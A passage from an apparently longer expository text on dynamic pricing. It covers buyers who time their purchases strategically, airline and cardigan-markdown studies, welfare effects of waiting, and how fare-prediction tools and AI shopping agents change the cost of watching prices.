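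If a returning buyer uses EXP3 or a similar method, the seller can take almost everything she is willing to pay. Such methods favor whatever has done best so far and adapt slowly when conditions change. Suppose she values each item at $1, and the seller gives away the first 100 items and then charges $2. Buying has gained her $100 in total, so she keeps buying, at a loss of $1 each time, until the gain is gone. After 200 rounds she has paid $200 for items worth $200 to her. Her regret is zero, because never buying would also have gained her nothing.

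A better algorithm protects her. In each round, it compares her own options and also checks whether she would have done better by acting like a buyer with a lower value. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who faces this algorithm earns at most T times the revenue of the best posted price, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round as T grows. The extra check plays the same role as the honest answer in step 1 of the single sale, and it restores the limit in the No Learning Theorem.

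## How many customers wait, and who gains from it

How much waiting harms a seller depends on how many customers wait, and they are hard to count. Someone who looks at a price and leaves may come back next week, buy from a competitor or lose interest, and the seller's records for that day look the same in each case. Marsh, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, followed visitors to a large North American airline's website for six months from November 2022. Among loyalty members who didn't book, more than 10% later searched the same route again. But people who hadn't logged in made 60% of the searches, and the airline couldn't recognize them when they returned because the site gave them a new session code each time. Members who searched again may also have been choosing dates rather than waiting for a lower fare.

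Researchers therefore usually infer waiting from total sales. They look for a dip before a price cut and a surge after it.

### Inferring waiting from airline bookings

Li, Granados and Netessine (2014), in *Are Consumers Strategic?*, estimate that 5.2% to 19.2% of air travelers are strategic, meaning that they put off buying when they expect the fare to fall. Li's dissertation, *Empirical Studies Of Revenue Management Practices* (2012), includes an earlier version of the study, which combined 4.5 million fares from four online travel agencies with 5.9 million bookings from the reservation systems that travel agents use. The data covered 111 routes and 45 departure dates in spring 2005. On average, the weekly fare fell from one week to the next about 40% of the time.

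The model has two kinds of customer. A myopic customer buys this week or leaves for good. A strategic customer who expects a lower fare waits one week, looks at the new fare, and then buys or leaves. Suppose that each week, 100 of the people who start looking for a ticket would pay $300 and 120 would pay $250. The fare is $300 this week and $250 next week, and then it rises.

| Share of customers who are strategic | Sales at $300 | Sales at $250 | Revenue |
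|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | $60,000 |
| 20% | 80 | 144 | $60,000 |

To recognize the dip and the surge, Li needs to know how many people would have bought at each fare if nobody had waited. Li can estimate this from weeks when the fare is rising, because nobody has a reason to wait then.

Weak demand alone could also produce a dip in sales before a fare cut, because airlines cut fares when tickets sell badly. Li deals with this by allowing some departure dates to be more popular than others and unusual demand to persist from week to week. The estimate then relies on the assumption that fares don't respond to the remaining variation in demand. If airline managers set fares using information about demand that the model leaves out, the model will count some weak demand as waiting.

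The estimates also depend on the assumption about how well travelers predict fares. For one route to Orlando, Li finds that 5% of travelers are strategic if they foresee next week's fare perfectly. The share is 29% if they make good forecasts that account for how airlines set fares, and 39% if they forecast only from past fares and similar information. The share is higher with weaker forecasts because some strategic travelers guess wrong and buy too early, so it takes more of them to explain the same shift in sales.

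The published range of 5.2% to 19.2% runs from the first to the third quartile of routes, so a quarter of routes had a larger share. *From Stream to Pool* cites it as the share of the population that is strategic, to support modeling buyers of cheap goods as myopic. In the dissertation's version, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 4.9% to 44.9%, and only 51 of the 111 estimates are statistically significant. The weekly data and the one-week limit on waiting also affect who counts as a waiting customer. Someone who waits three days, for example, isn't counted. When Li let travelers wait for two weeks in a simpler version, the estimated share was similar but slightly smaller.

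### What waiting costs airlines

In the table, the airline earns the same $60,000 with and without waiting. It loses $50 on each of the 20 people who would have paid $300, but gains $250 from each of four people who would otherwise have left at the $300 fare. Which effect is larger depends on the route. Li simulated two routes, first with all customers myopic and then with all of them strategic. Revenue fell by 0.4% to 1.0% on a business route and rose by 0.2% to 1.4% on the leisure route to Orlando, where more people would have left at the higher fare. For the middle 90% of all routes, the change was between −2.7% and +1.0%, even if travelers foresaw fares perfectly.

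Li also simulated an airline that promises never to lower a fare. Revenue rose by about 3% on the median route but fell by 2.4% to 3.7% on the Orlando route. In the University of Michigan's *Outsmarting the airlines on price could get harder*, Li says the right strategy could raise airlines' revenue by 3% to 5%.

Little of that gain seems to come from stopping customers from waiting. On the business route, simulated revenue with the actual mix of customers is within 0.05% of revenue with no strategic customers, so ending the waiting could hardly raise it. The promise still adds 2.9% to 3.6%, because it raises the average fare by about 9% and business travelers mostly accept the increase.

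Airlines may since have moved closer to such a policy. Marsh and colleagues tracked fares for 519 combinations of route and departure date, and the airline's or a competitor's fare ever fell between one check and the next in only 50 of them. The sample covered only eight pairs of cities, all served from the airline's hubs. Where fares rarely fall, a traveler who knows this buys at once, and her bookings look just like those of someone who never thinks ahead. The share of people who wait therefore depends partly on the seller's own pricing.

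### Shoppers who watch for a markdown

Clothing retailers cut prices more predictably than airlines do, though customers may not know when the cuts will come. Moon, Bimpikis and Mendelson study a North American retailer in *Randomized Markdowns and Online Monitoring*. The retailer sells each cardigan first at its list price, then at about half the list price, and finally at about 28% of it. It keeps the dates of the cuts unpredictable so that customers don't learn to wait for them. The first cut came after a median of 69 days, and for half of the cardigans it came between day 48 and day 90.

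The researchers used data on individual customers' visits and purchases to fit a model to 98 cardigan styles. In the model, each customer decides how often to check the website and whether to buy when she does. About 18% of customers are bargain hunters, who are sensitive to price and for whom one more visit a month costs about $2 in time and trouble. For everyone else it costs about $25. While a cardigan is at its list price, a bargain hunter visits about 30 times and another customer about four times. Bargain hunters make 61% of the visits in that period but only 16% of the purchases.

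The 18% is not directly comparable with the airline figure. Both of Moon and colleagues' customer groups think ahead and may wait for a markdown, but most of these customers find it too much trouble to keep checking. The model also treats one-time and newly arriving shoppers as a separate group that doesn't look ahead.

Moon and colleagues then simulated a retailer that reprices freely as its stock and customers change. It has the problem Coase described. If it has many cardigans left, customers expect a price cut, so it has to order few to keep its high prices believable. A retailer that commits to random markdown dates can order 133% more stock and earns 81% more profit than one that reprices freely. At the prices the retailer actually charged, the advantage is 49%. These results come from simulations, not a test in shops, and depend on the assumption that customers know how much stock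 is left, although a version of the model with less informed customers gave similar estimates of their behavior.

Waiting seems to cost clothing retailers more than it costs airlines. Moon and colleagues cite a 2012 study of seasonal clothing in which Soysal and Krishnamurthi estimated that waiting costs the retailer 8.8% of revenue if it adjusts its stock to strategic customers and 34.6% if it doesn't.

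### Stockpiling and durable goods

The share of customers who wait is harder to estimate from studies of other markets. Hendel and Nevo studied supermarket sales again in 2013, using data on soft drinks. Moon and colleagues summarize the finding this way: stores hold frequent sales at unpredictable times because the shoppers who care most about price also have the most room to store soda. These shoppers stock up during a sale, and the others pay the regular price when they run out. Customers also look ahead in Nair's 2007 study of video-game prices.

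Li points out that most studies of this kind assume that customers look ahead, and then estimate what they like. Researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance because sales data seldom reveal both preferences and patience, a difficulty that also affects a two-price experiment. These studies can show that forward-looking behavior explains the data well, but not how many customers look ahead. Li names two studies that seek direct evidence. Chevalier and Goolsbee tested whether students who buy textbooks anticipate new editions, and Moon and colleagues report that they do. An unpublished 2011 paper by Hendel and Nevo estimates what fraction of shoppers stock up during sales. In a laboratory experiment by Osadchiy and Bendoly, 38% of the subjects timed their purchases strategically.

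### Whether customers gain by waiting

Waiting can save one customer money but still hurt customers as a group, because the seller changes its prices in response. Suppose 100 people value a product at $10, 30 value it at $7 and 30 at $6. If nobody waits, the seller charges $10 and later $6. It earns $1,360, and the $7 customers gain $1 each. Any one of the $10 customers could save $4 by waiting for the lower price.

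If all the customers willing to pay $10 wait for the sale, a seller that can commit to its prices does better without one. It earns $1,000 from a constant price of $10, $910 from $7 and $960 from $6, so it always charges $10. Compared with a sale for which nobody waits, the seller loses $360, the customers willing to pay $7 lose the $1 each would have gained by buying at $6, and 60 people go without the product.

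Aflaki, Feldman and Swinney (2016), in *Becoming Strategic*, study a market in which customers decide whether to make the effort of timing their purchases. They find that the seller, the customers and society as a whole can all be better off when timing takes more effort. They suggest that this helps explain why some firms that make strategic buying difficult still attract plenty of demand. It also complicates the usual advice to commit to future prices. A published price schedule saves customers the work of forecasting, so more of them may become strategic, and the seller can earn less than if it had kept its freedom to change prices. Random markdowns avoid some of this problem because customers still have to keep checking prices, even though the retailer has committed itself.

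These results describe what can happen in a model. In Li's simulations of the leisure route, both sides gained because some travelers bought tickets they otherwise would not have bought.

### Tools that make waiting cheaper

Fare-prediction websites offer the most direct evidence of what happens when waiting gets easier. Farecast, later part of Microsoft's Bing, told travelers whether to buy now or wait, based on its forecast of fares over the next seven days. Li reports that its predictions were right about 75% of the time. *Fare Prediction Websites and Transaction Prices* compares routes before and after such predictions became available, and finds that travelers paid about 4% to 6% less afterward. The reduction was similar for cheap and expensive tickets.

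This is more than Li's simulations would suggest. On the two example routes, the average fare paid fell by less than 3% when every customer became strategic and could foresee fares perfectly. Li's travelers can wait for only one week, which may explain part of the difference. The fare study also measures only what people paid, so waiting is the likely explanation for its result but was not observed. Revenue may have fallen by less than fares did, since some travelers may have bought only because fares were lower.

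AI agents that shop for customers could make watching prices take almost no effort. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such agents, including ChatGPT's agent mode and Amazon's Rufus, affect markets by making it easier to check whether a product is suitable. Customers in its model arrive, search and leave within a single round, so the theory doesn't cover waiting for a lower price.

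In Moon and colleagues' simulations, which are more relevant, the retailer benefits from customers who watch closely, because everyone else then worries that the cardigan will sell out. Raising the cost of checking by 10% for customers who aren't bargain hunters lowers the retailer's profit by 3.1%, and making checking as costly for bargain hunters as for the others lowers it by 1.0%. The benefit may not extend to an agent that checks all day at no cost. Moon and colleagues find that a retailer would have no reason to randomize its markdowns if checking were free, and a shop that can always restock gains nothing from the fear of selling out.

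With a target-price alert, a customer can tell an agent to buy a $50 sweater when it reaches $30. She then acts like a patient buyer who values the sweater at $30, even if she would pay $45. The agent doesn't have to forecast anything and can wait for months. A shop that ran the alerts itself would know who was still waiting, though not the most they would pay. Li's data are from 2005 and Moon and colleagues' from 2010 to 2012, so neither estimate covers customers with such agents.

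### Which models of waiting fit the evidence

On most airline routes, strategic customers are a minority, and they wait only when they expect fares to fall. If 19.2% of travelers are strategic and fares fall in 40% of weeks, only about 8% of would-be buyers wait in an average week. That is well below the 27.5% at which Mohammadi's florist would settle on the wrong demand. But a seller that tests prices at random creates more price drops to wait for, and even a minority can distort the test. If 19.2% of customers wait with a discount factor of 0.9 and the rest never do, a coin-flip experiment with traced arrivals makes demand look almost 1.9 times as sensitive to price as it is. A small share of strategic customers also doesn't remove the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case, because regret shrinks only with the cube root of the cost of a price drop.

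These customers are more like forward-looking buyers than window buyers, since neither the airlines nor the clothing retailer published their prices in advance. How long they wait is mostly unknown. Li assumes a week, while some of the retailer's customers watched a cardigan for months. After each price change, Feldman and colleagues' algorithm ignores sales for twice the longest wait. If customers waited up to 69 days, the median time to the first markdown, the algorithm would ignore 138 days of sales, but the retailer usually reached its clearance price by day 112.

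Arrivals are not i.i.d., but they do follow patterns. On the airline's website, customers who booked in the last week before departure paid 95% more than those who booked over 30 days ahead, and people traveling alone made up a larger share of late searches. A seller can learn this pattern because it repeats for every flight. Li finds that unusual demand persists from week to week, which is a bigger problem for the seller and is closer to the drifting revenue in the lower-bound proofs.

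The data on cardigans and soda suggest that the customers who care most about price also find it easiest to wait or stock up. Li finds a similar link on the business route but not on the leisure route. Where the link holds, well-timed sales can earn more than the best fixed price, which is the benchmark for a bandit algorithm's regret.
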